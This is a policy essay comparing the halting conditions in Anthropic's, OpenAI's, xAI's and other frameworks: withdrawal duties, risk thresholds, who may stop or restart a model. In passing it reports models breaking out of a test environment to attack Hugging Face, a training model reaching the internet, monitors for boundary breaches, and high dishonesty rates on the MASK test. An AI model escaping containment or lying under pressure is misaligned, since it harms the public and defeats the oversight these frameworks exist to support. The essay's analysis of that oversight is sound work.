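Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real. The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which Anthropic leaves partly implicit. That premise is only that the loss could outweigh the benefit, so the argument shows that a promise to pause in every case would sometimes be a mistake. This is a reason to have an exception, but it does not establish what Anthropic should do by default.

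The old policy already had an exception, so version 3.0 is not quite right to describe it as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that the original 2023 policy had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", and conclude that Anthropic's commitments had always been conditional in principle.

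In 2026, Anthropic mainly changed the default. It used to need grounds for relaxing its safeguards, and now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in the new policy that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. Uncertainty about competitors used to leave the duty to stop in place, but now it leaves Anthropic free to continue.

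### Competitor exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has an exception similar to the one in Anthropic's old footnote. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's exception is tighter than Anthropic's, which set no such minimum for safeguards and could apply before the competitor had released anything.

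Google DeepMind's ordinary test of security already allows for comparison with competitors. In its February 2025 framework, the company also described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic chose much the same structure a year later.

These exceptions could weaken a halting condition even if its wording stayed the same. Suppose a framework required Kestrel to be withdrawn because its safeguards had fallen below the required standard. If a competitor had released a similar model with worse safeguards, the company could lower the standard, and Kestrel might then pass. OpenAI's requirement to announce the adjustment is valuable because outsiders might otherwise never learn that a model had failed the original test.

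### What would a lone pause cost?

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic restated its case in June 2026, arguing that a pause by a single company would change who leads the field without creating the wider deliberation needed. A credible slowdown would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

Williams and Freund think a pause would have benefits that this leaves out. It would be a credible signal that Anthropic thinks the risks are serious, and might prompt governments and other companies to address the collective-action problem. A Risk Report that found the risk unacceptable but still justified deployment would not get the same reaction. They also think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. However, their concern is limited because they had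 always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

The cost of a pause also depends heavily on its length, and there is now some evidence about short pauses. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that chief executive Dario Amodei called the delays costly and described the six-week delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier. It also introduced a 14-day wait, which may grow longer, before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

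Anthropic evidently believes that it can stop for six weeks without letting its least careful competitors take the lead. This does not refute the third premise, which is most plausible for a pause with no known end. But it suggests that the company can tolerate a pause of some length, and it could promise a pause of that length in advance. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a halting condition of a sort, though a very remote one, and it appears in an essay instead of the policy.

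### What is a promise worth if its maker can rewrite it?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made later trust and coordination harder. He quotes an exchange in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic rebuked a critic who found the policy unclear about when the company would pause, replying that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him.

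Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that the policy could easily have seemed more binding than it was. The documents support his account of the wording, but a company that benefits from seeming more bound than it is has some responsibility for correcting that impression.

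Commentators disagree less about whether Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka thinks the company was right to abandon it but should still answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic change the policy openly now than quietly break it later. Williams and Freund compare three options: keep the commitment and pause when it requires, keep it but use the exception instead of pausing, or drop it openly and add other measures. They favour the third, partly because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

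A promise of this kind still has some value. Anthropic must publish each new version with a record of the changes, so it cannot quietly delete a rule, and it lost some trust over this rewrite. But a company might accept that loss of trust if withdrawing its main model would mean losing a great deal of revenue. Anthropic could also make the change quickly, because version 3.4 lets it publish changes on the day they take effect, whereas version 2.2 required it to publish them beforehand. Requiring perhaps three months' notice before any halting condition is weakened would make the promise more reliable, with little disadvantage unless the competition changed very suddenly.

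Mowshowitz now regards Anthropic's commitments as only statements of intent, and expects the company to do whatever it thinks best at the time. He has also promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Whether the November delays qualify depends on what counts as extended. Either way, they would show that Anthropic is willing to pause, not that it is bound to.

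### Does the argument apply to withdrawing one model?

Anthropic's announcement does not discuss the withdrawal clause, and the collective-action argument fits it poorly. Under version 2.2, a company that withdrew Kestrel would have replaced it with a less capable model and gone on training, selling and doing safety research. It would have lost some customers and revenue, and it could have lost its lead if its best model stayed withdrawn for long. But these losses are much smaller than the loss the third premise describes.

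The effect on total risk depends on the kind of danger. A person who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. Withdrawing Kestrel therefore achieves little if a competitor's model gives the same help, but it removes almost all of the danger if no other model does. The old footnote already allowed for the first case.

Loss of control is different because each dangerous system adds to the risk. Suppose two companies each run a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%, and withdrawing either model cuts it to 1%, even if the other company keeps running its own.

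Withdrawing a model is also easier to verify than pausing training. Anthropic worried in June that nobody could be sure a competitor had paused, because companies can hide training runs. A company cannot easily hide that it is still selling a model to the public, although it could keep using the model internally.

The difficulty of the higher safety levels does not explain the change either. The withdrawal clause concerned ASL-3, which Anthropic had put in place in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and which it still promises to maintain. Anthropic could have kept a duty to withdraw any model for which it could no longer maintain ASL-3. In their three options, Williams and Freund treat the commitment to pause as a whole and do not consider keeping only this part, though they do think Anthropic could have made more unilateral commitments.

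A better reason for dropping the clause is that it can discourage a company from finding or reporting danger. Williams and Freund note that when crossing a threshold triggers very costly measures, a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed one. A duty to withdraw a model has the same drawback, because staff may look less hard for a bad result if they know it will take the main product off the market. Outside testers would reduce this problem. Removing the duty may make a company more candid about a danger, but it also leaves the company free to keep selling the model after admitting the danger.

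Amodei seems to accept that some releases should be undone. In an earlier essay, he compared AI models to aircraft and argued for a law that would require testing and have releases "blocked or reversed" if the models fell short of high safety standards. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would address the collective-action problem. But Anthropic would not need to wait for its competitors before adopting the same rule for dangers that only its own model poses.

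## What should trigger a halt, and how strong must the evidence be?

Anthropic's old withdrawal rule applied when the company found that a model needed safeguards it could not provide. Companies could also stop a model for other reasons, and for any of them they could act early on suspicion or wait for proof. A useful halting condition must specify both what the company is looking for and how sure it must be.

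### Six kinds of trigger

Most frameworks start from a test result showing that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, requires the company to "halt further development" of a model at the framework's highest level, Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A failed safeguard can also be a trigger. Under G42's rule, for example, the company must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the required level of safeguards. Such a trigger suits models already in service, because a new jailbreak can set it off.

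A company may also respond to a model's behaviour, such as an unprompted attempt to get around security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company expects staff to pause activity in internal training and test runs if its monitors flag that activity as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

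The clearest incident-based trigger is the shutdown clause in xAI (2026), although xAI only "may" act on it. The clause covers imminent threats as well as harm already done, which is sensible because a company that waits for harm acts too late to protect the first victims.

Changes outside the company can make an unchanged model more dangerous. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) proposed that developers watch for such changes, including a rise in criminals' use of language models for hacking and new tools that people connect to the models. In existing frameworks, however, outside changes mostly weaken the case for a halt. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their competitor exceptions, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that Microsoft and Amazon judge a model by how much risk it adds to what is already available. As rival models improve, the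 same model adds less and looks safer. Many small additions can still amount to a large increase in danger, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

Finally, a government could order a halt, as the testing law that Amodei proposed would allow. The incident procedures that OpenAI and xAI publish mention authorities only as a source of warnings or as recipients of reports. A company must obey a lawful order even if its framework doesn't mention one, which makes this omission less serious. But a framework could still state how quickly the company could comply.

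Frameworks therefore give the most guidance on when capability results or safeguards should trigger a halt, and companies mainly check these before launch. They give much less guidance on incidents, and almost none on outside changes or government orders.

### Pairing a measure of danger with a measure of safeguards

A model with dangerous abilities may be acceptable if its safeguards are strong, and a harmless model may be acceptable even if its safeguards are weak, so Campos and colleagues measure both danger and safeguards. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measures danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of conversations a month that involve a successful jailbreak, measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes its threshold, the safeguards must be strong enough to meet the control indicator's threshold.

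The limits depend on how much risk is tolerable. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example based on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must keep it at security level 3 so that the risk of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. Any two of the score, the security level and the tolerable risk determine the third. If society would tolerate only a 0.1% risk, the developer would need stronger security at the same score or would have to act at a lower score.

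Suppose that Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier, scores 65% and has only level-2 security. Campos and colleagues would require its maker to raise security to level 3 and, if it cannot, to pause development until it can. If Kestrel scored 40%, level-2 security would not trigger any action.

The hold applies to development. For released models, Campos and colleagues ask developers to keep monitoring both indicators and suggest that serious incidents could prompt new safeguards, but they do not prescribe withdrawal. The same logic extends easily to withdrawal. A company could promise to withdraw a model that exceeds its risk limit if the control indicator falls short and the company cannot restore it within, say, 48 hours. The deadline matters because otherwise the company can always say that it is still working on the fix.

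Choosing the limits is harder. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, which could establish, for instance, which hacking tasks a model would have to perform to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company. They acknowledge that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given pair of limits keeps risk below the tolerable level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adopts the same pairs and asks companies to justify them with models of how harm would occur.

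### xAI's numerical limits

xAI used to publish limits of the kind that this approach needs. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI (2025) set two "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a set of biology and chemistry queries. It also needed a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The test puts a model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, asks separately what it believes, and counts the cases in which it contradicts its own belief.

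Both limits were lenient. If a model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions at random, someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Test results also vary by chance. In a 100-question test, a model that answers 7% of restricted questions on average would pass about one time in six, so enforcing a strict limit requires a large test or a safety margin.

The limits at least let outsiders notice a breach and see that xAI would release a model that failed its own test. Six days after the date on the framework, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, saying the result did not raise serious concerns because the company did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, though it acknowledged that they could. The card did not mention the limit. A post on the forum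 LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, pointed out that the limit contained no exception for a model's intended use. The post also called both limits nearly meaningless as evidence of safety, which may be right.

xAI's two limits are better read as conditions for deploying a model than as triggers for halting one already in service. xAI presented them as criteria for deployment and stated no consequence if a deployed model exceeded them. The shutdown clause used a separate test that did not refer to either limit. xAI also allowed that the benefits of a deployment might outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. However, xAI wrote of "maintaining" the two rates, which suggests a continuing duty, and in its December revision xAI (2025) listed alerts about "threshold breaches" among the ways it might discover an incident. On this reading, xAI did not keep to its own conditions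 for deployment in the case of the coding model.

Later results show that whether a model passes can depend on how it is tested. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for another xAI model, reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering, which would pass, and 63% when it does not, which would fail. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4.

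The June 2026 framework dropped both numbers. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* later reported 1.9%, but on a version of the test that no longer counts a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. The new version may well be fairer, but a limit of 1 in 2 would mean something different on it than on the original. A company that adopts a numerical trigger should therefore specify the version of the test and the settings of the model, and publicly reset the limit whenever it changes either.

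### Proof of danger, or failure to rule it out

A company can wait to act until it has established that a model is dangerous, or it can act when it cannot rule danger out. xAI's shutdown clause requires the stronger evidence, since xAI must first determine that letting the system run would unjustifiably increase a risk.

OpenAI used the looser standard in August 2026. Based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model has this ability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do this, but it paused the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

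The choice of standard matters most when the tests are weak. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has one. Establishing that may require human experts or expensive outside evaluations. If Kestrel is on sale and its maker must prove danger before acting, customers keep using the model in the meantime, and the company loses nothing by working slowly. If the company must act unless it can rule out danger, it has a reason to pay for better tests quickly.

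However, companies can't apply the looser standard literally to every withdrawal. No test rules out every dangerous ability, so a company that withdrew any model it was unsure about would soon have to withdraw them all. OpenAI's response to its doubts about Astra was much milder than a full shutdown. In an earlier version of its framework, Google DeepMind also allowed for a partial response. It set alert thresholds below its critical levels and said that its response to an alert "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold.

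There is also an argument for waiting in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 revision. It treats misuse of biology and hacking abilities as a relatively low-stakes problem for models that users reach over a network, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. This is plausible for many kinds of crime but much less reassuring for a biological weapon, where the first serious misuse could be irreversible. The argument also assumes that the company would notice and act quickly.

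### How likely must the danger be?

A company can avoid choosing between the two standards by asking how probable the danger must be to justify a stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. A needless stop costs C, in lost sales and disruption to customers. A justified stop averts harm L, after subtracting what the stop itself costs. On average, the two choices lose:

- stopping: (1 − p) × C
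- continuing: p × L

Stopping is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives a threshold:

p* = C / (C + L)

Suppose a needless withdrawal of Kestrel would cost $50 million and a justified one would avert $5 billion of harm. Then p* is 50 / 5,050, or about 1%, so the company should withdraw the model even if it is 98% sure that nothing is wrong.

L is the least certain value. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of severe AI risks are mostly qualitative, and that numerical estimates are often based on expert judgment instead of past data. Official thresholds for a catastrophe also differ widely. California's law, which xAI quotes, sets the threshold at $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the UK's National Risk Register, cited by the Forum, sets it at tens of billions of pounds. The table keeps C at $50 million and changes only L.

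| Harm averted (L) | Where the figure comes from | Threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Equal to the cost of stopping | 50% |
| $500 million | The hacking example of Campos and colleagues | 9.1% |
| $1 billion | California's lower limit for property damage | 4.8% |
| $5 billion | The Kestrel example | 1.0% |
| $20 billion | A figure in the tens of billions | 0.25% |

When L is uncertain, the company should use the average value of L, which may be far from the most likely value. If there is a 90% chance that L is $500 million and a 10% chance that it is $50 billion, the average is $5.45 billion and p* is about 0.9%. A company that used only the most likely figure would not halt the system until the danger was ten times as probable.

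The company bears most of C, but much of L falls on other people. If Kestrel's maker would bear only a tenth of the $5 billion, through lawsuits and lost trust, the threshold that best served its own interests would be about 9% instead of 1%. This is a good reason for a company to fix the threshold before it faces the cost of a particular halt.

Nobody can calculate p* precisely for a real model. Still, the threshold reaches 50% only if the harm averted is no larger than the loss from stopping, and frameworks are meant for far larger harms. A rule that requires a company to show that danger is more likely than not before a halt is therefore too demanding for these risks.

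### False alarms

A low threshold produces many needless stops. If Kestrel's maker stopped it 100 times, each time on evidence that barely reached 1%, about 99 of those stops would be mistakes. They would cost $4.95 billion, and the one justified stop would avert $5 billion. The company would come out slightly ahead, but its staff would probably have stopped taking alarms seriously long before the hundredth, and many customers would have left.

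The formula leaves this out unless C includes the effect of a false alarm on later decisions. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real $5 billion danger will arise later, and each false alarm makes the company 10 percentage points less likely to act on it. Each false alarm then costs a further $50 million on average, which doubles C and raises p* to about 2%. These figures are invented, and the effect could be larger, but only an enormous effect would justify waiting for proof.

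A company can also reduce the cost of false alarms by restricting a model before withdrawing it. If switching off Kestrel's answers on biology costs $1 million and averts the same harm as a full withdrawal, the threshold for doing so is only 0.02%. The company could restrict the model on weak evidence, run better tests, and withdraw it if the restriction fails or the evidence grows stronger. Paired indicators also help, because an alarming test score alone does not trigger a halt while the safeguards are working.

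### What delay costs

The threshold can't trigger a halt until someone at the company has the evidence, which may arrive long after the misuse begins. Suppose criminals find a jailbreak for Kestrel and make 200 attempts an hour to get forbidden help, of which 5%, or 10 an hour, succeed. If the company takes 24 hours to notice, 6 hours to decide what to do and 1 hour to cut off access, the criminals succeed 310 times over those 31 hours.

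| Change | Hours to cut-off | Successes | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 310 | 0 |
| Notice in 4 hours instead of 24 | 11 | 110 | 200 |
| Decide in 1 hour instead of 6 | 26 | 260 | 50 |
| Both | 6 | 60 | 250 |

Saving an hour prevents the same number of successes at either stage, but here the company has far more time to save in detection. That could change if it set a high standard of proof, such as requiring staff to consult outside experts before they could call the misuse dangerous. Each day the consultation added would allow another 240 successes. Better safeguards would also help, since halving the success rate to 2.5% would prevent 155 successes even if the company reacted no faster.

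At 10 successes an hour, the first comes after about six minutes on average. The damage from fraud or ordinary hacking grows with each success, so a company that cuts off access within six hours still prevents most of it. If one success is enough to cause a catastrophe, six hours is far too slow, and the company has to act on evidence it can obtain before any misuse, such as a capability result or a test of its safeguards.

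## Who can order a halt, and who can end it?

If nobody on duty has the authority to stop a deployed model, it will keep running even when there is strong evidence that it is dangerous. Frameworks mostly describe who approves a release. Four powers matter once a model is in service, and frameworks often merge them.

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday an engineer sees criminals using a jailbreak to get hacking help from Kestrel, the imaginary model from earlier. Someone needs the power to halt Kestrel at once, before anyone has established the facts. Once the facts are clearer, someone more senior has to decide whether the halt should continue. A chief executive or board may be able to overrule the halt if they think it was unnecessary. If it was justified, someone eventually has to judge that the company has fixed the problem and allow a restart.

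A company may need different people to order a halt and to end it. A halt has to happen quickly, so whoever is on duty should be able to order it. The decision to restart can wait for a careful review, but the pressure to hurry grows with every day of lost sales.

### Anthropic's decision path

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ties decisions about models to its regular Risk Reports. Internal experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. Afterwards they send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board.

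The board and the trust have more power when Anthropic compares itself with rivals. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high, but justifies going ahead largely because its own models add little to it, both bodies must approve the report. Either can therefore veto an argument that could excuse a dangerous model. However, the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison plays a "major role", and the two executives see the report first.

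This process is too slow for an emergency. Anthropic publishes extra analyses between reports, but only when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal one is significantly riskier. A new jailbreak for Kestrel would meet neither condition, so months could pass before the process required a decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" and could presumably act sooner, but the policy doesn't explicitly give anyone the power to stop a model immediately.

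It also does not cover a disagreement between the two executives. A disagreement before launch would probably block the release, because both must approve it, but a disagreement after launch could leave the model running.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. The company promises to investigate promptly and to tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. But the policy no longer requires Anthropic to withdraw a dangerous model, so leaving Kestrel in service might not be a breach.

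### OpenAI's decision path

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff on the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence and make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board may reverse them or require a different course.

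OpenAI also has an emergency route for severe risks that develop quickly. The company can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently, and the group's chair should coordinate with leadership for "immediate reaction as needed". The chair has no stated power to act alone. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent emergency route.

The advisory group is not very independent. Leadership appoints its chair and members, chooses whether to reappoint members after a year, and may make decisions without the group. The board committee is further from management. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, OpenAI had made Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter the committee's chair, and chief executive Sam Altman was no longer a member. The board can overrule Altman, so it could withdraw a model he wanted to keep or restore one he had withdrawn.

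Under OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk in the European Union. OpenAI does not say in the framework whether that board could take a model off the European market.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI "may" discuss its conclusions with the advisory group. Neither review determines who can withdraw a model after release.

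### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The people who make these decisions depend on others to identify dangers. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

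Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, summarised the Financial Times report and added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It gave the same statement to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the reply.

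The two accounts disagree on whether the team still exists, but largely agree that senior staff now divide its work by subject. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, would stay at OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian news report. OpenAI's statement named no successor, although the company's governance framework lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes to it.

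On paper, the reorganisation did not take away anyone's power to halt a model, because the Preparedness Framework gives the preparedness team no formal role in that decision. OpenAI also continued its assessments, and reached its cautious finding about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, about a week after the reported change.

The greater concern is danger that spans several areas, such as a self-improving model that uses its hacking skills to escape control. Separate specialists could each see only part of it. Jain and the advisory group may well combine their findings, but warnings from all three areas would then go through one person before reaching the chief executive.

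### Where other companies' texts are silent

Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who decides. Version 2.0 named three internal councils, which version 3.0 replaced with an "appropriate governance function", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study of published documents by the research organisation SaferAI. Microsoft gives designated senior executives authority over risks, which the study rates as the clearest ownership of risk among the twelve companies it covers. Meta's earlier framework mentioned a leadership team that makes decisions. None of the three companies scored above 10% for escalation procedures, which would determine whom an engineer should call about a problem with a deployed system.

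The table covers the two companies whose texts say most, and leaves aside orders from governments.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | Nobody named | Safety, security and research teams, for internal training and tests; unnamed "response teams" contain other incidents |
| Confirm the stop | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, by implication | Chief executive or delegate |
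| Overrule the stop | Not stated | Board |
| Allow a restart | Not stated; presumably the same two executives | Not stated; presumably the chief executive or delegate |

Someone may have the power to order or end a halt even if the company's framework doesn't say who. Anthropic's board, for example, could presumably overrule its executives whether or not the policy mentions it. But a company that leaves the question open may have to settle it during an emergency.

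### Should the people who bear the cost decide?

At both companies, the chief executive has a large say in whether to halt a model and is also responsible for revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to ETV Bharat, or roughly $110 million a day. Withdrawing one model would cost less than that, because many customers would switch to another OpenAI model, but a long withdrawal could still be very expensive for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

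This can affect even an honest executive, because evidence of danger is usually ambiguous and the reassuring interpretation is easier to accept when the alternative costs hundreds of millions of dollars. As the earlier calculation showed, a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm has reason to wait until the danger is about nine times as probable.

Other high-risk industries reduce this conflict by separating the people who assess risks from those who decide what to do about them. SaferAI found little sign of this in AI companies' frameworks. The median score for governance was 20%, and the results for individual safeguards varied widely:

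| Safeguard | Scores across twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Dedicated executive risk officer | Median 0%; Anthropic 75%, nobody else above 25% |
| Internal audit | Seven companies at 0%; Microsoft highest at 50% |
| Management risk committee | Median 0%; G42 90% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver 90%; nine companies at 10% or below |
| Rules for deciding whether to proceed | Ten companies at 50% or above |

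The last row suggests that companies document how they approve a model much better than how anyone independent could challenge the approval. OpenAI scores well on board oversight but is one of the seven companies that received no credit for internal audit. The scores cover only published documents, so a company may have better arrangements that it hasn't published.

SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, and could not tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them. Under the current policy, the officer decides jointly with the chief executive, and also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. An officer who approved Kestrel's release might therefore have to judge whether that release broke the rules. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving staff other people to report to, including a board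 member when the complaint concerns the officer.

Amazon has a similar problem at an earlier stage. If a model exceeds one of Amazon's critical thresholds, the evaluators report this to the company's lawyers, its chief security officer and the senior vice-president whose team developed the model. That executive may understand the model best, but also has a strong interest in releasing it.

### The case for a single decider

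One defence of the chief executive's role is that somebody has to be accountable. If several groups can block a decision, each can blame the others, and a committee that cannot agree may leave a dangerous model running. OpenAI's framework comes close to this argument when it says the advisory group cannot "filibuster", meaning leadership can act without it.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, objected that OpenAI treated decisions to proceed and to halt alike. It proposed that all four groups involved must approve a risky deployment, so that any one could veto it.

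Giving each of four groups a veto makes missed dangers less likely but false alarms more common. Suppose each group has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger, and the groups judge independently. A single decider would miss the danger 20% of the time, while all four would miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). If each group wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, at least one of the four will object to about 34% of them. Both effects would be smaller in practice because groups within one company share evidence and incentives.

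Accountability is a persuasive reason to let one person stop a model, but it does not require letting that person keep the model running over everyone else's objections. OpenAI could let its chief executive order a halt without going through the advisory group, and require the group's agreement to keep a model in service after a serious warning. Accountability also depends on other people learning what the person in charge did. OpenAI documents the advisory group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations, but the company does not promise to tell the public when the chief executive rejects them.

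### Giving duty staff the power to stop

A company can also avoid the conflict of interest in the first few hours by letting duty staff order stops that are easy to reverse. OpenAI does this for some internal work. Its 30-minute limit for clearing the most serious alerts puts the burden on whoever wants to continue. The alerts go to the research team, which may want its run to finish, but also to the safety and security teams.

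OpenAI can detect and stop some problems quickly. When a model in training reached the internet in September, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in research runs within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. At these speeds, waiting for a senior executive could easily take longer than all the other steps.

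In the earlier misuse example, which involves a released model, letting duty staff act as soon as they notice the misuse removes the six hours spent on a decision and reduces the number of successes from 310 to 250. If the company also notices within 4 hours, delegation reduces the number from 110 to 50, preventing more than half of the remaining harm.

Stopping a public model affects far more people than pausing a training run, so a company may reasonably want a senior person involved soon. It could let duty staff withdraw Kestrel for, say, 12 hours while executives review the evidence. The rule would also have to cover what happens if nobody does so in time. If the stop expired automatically, a dangerous model could return to service because an executive failed to respond. It is safer for the stop to continue until someone takes responsibility for ending it.

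Companies should delegate only reversible measures to duty staff, who should not be able to delete a model's weights, for example. Duty staff also need practice and some protection from blame, or they may hesitate to use their authority. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills and refers to risk teams with the authority "to intervene", though SaferAI notes that the teams' exact roles are unclear. OpenAI's 2025 framework gave safety drills a lower priority, in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards.

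### Who allows the restart?

Frameworks give the least detail about restarts. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI checked paused research workloads one at a time before letting them resume. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the company restarted its largest run ten days later. Neither account names the person who approved the restart.

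OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it expects to update its framework before reaching that level. The advisory group recommends changes to the framework, and leadership decides on them. The chief executive can therefore both set the conditions for a restart and judge whether OpenAI has met them, unless the board intervenes.

Anthropic separates these roles somewhat better. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, but the board must approve them after consulting the trust. This would make it harder for the two executives to end a halt by rewriting the rule that required it, but the policy no longer contains such a rule for released models.

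A company could go further and require a board committee to approve any restart after a serious safety halt. Kestrel's chief executive could then withdraw the model without consulting anyone, but would need the committee's approval to bring it back.

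## What did OpenAI stop in 2026, and did its framework require it?

OpenAI halted parts of its work six times in 2026. Most of these halts went further than its Preparedness Framework required. But in the case that most clearly met the framework's condition for halting, the framework seems to have required a wider halt than OpenAI carried out.

### High and Critical

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, sets a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical, for each of three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model might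 automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

In biology and cybersecurity, High mainly sets conditions for deployment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing the model and adequate security while developing it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

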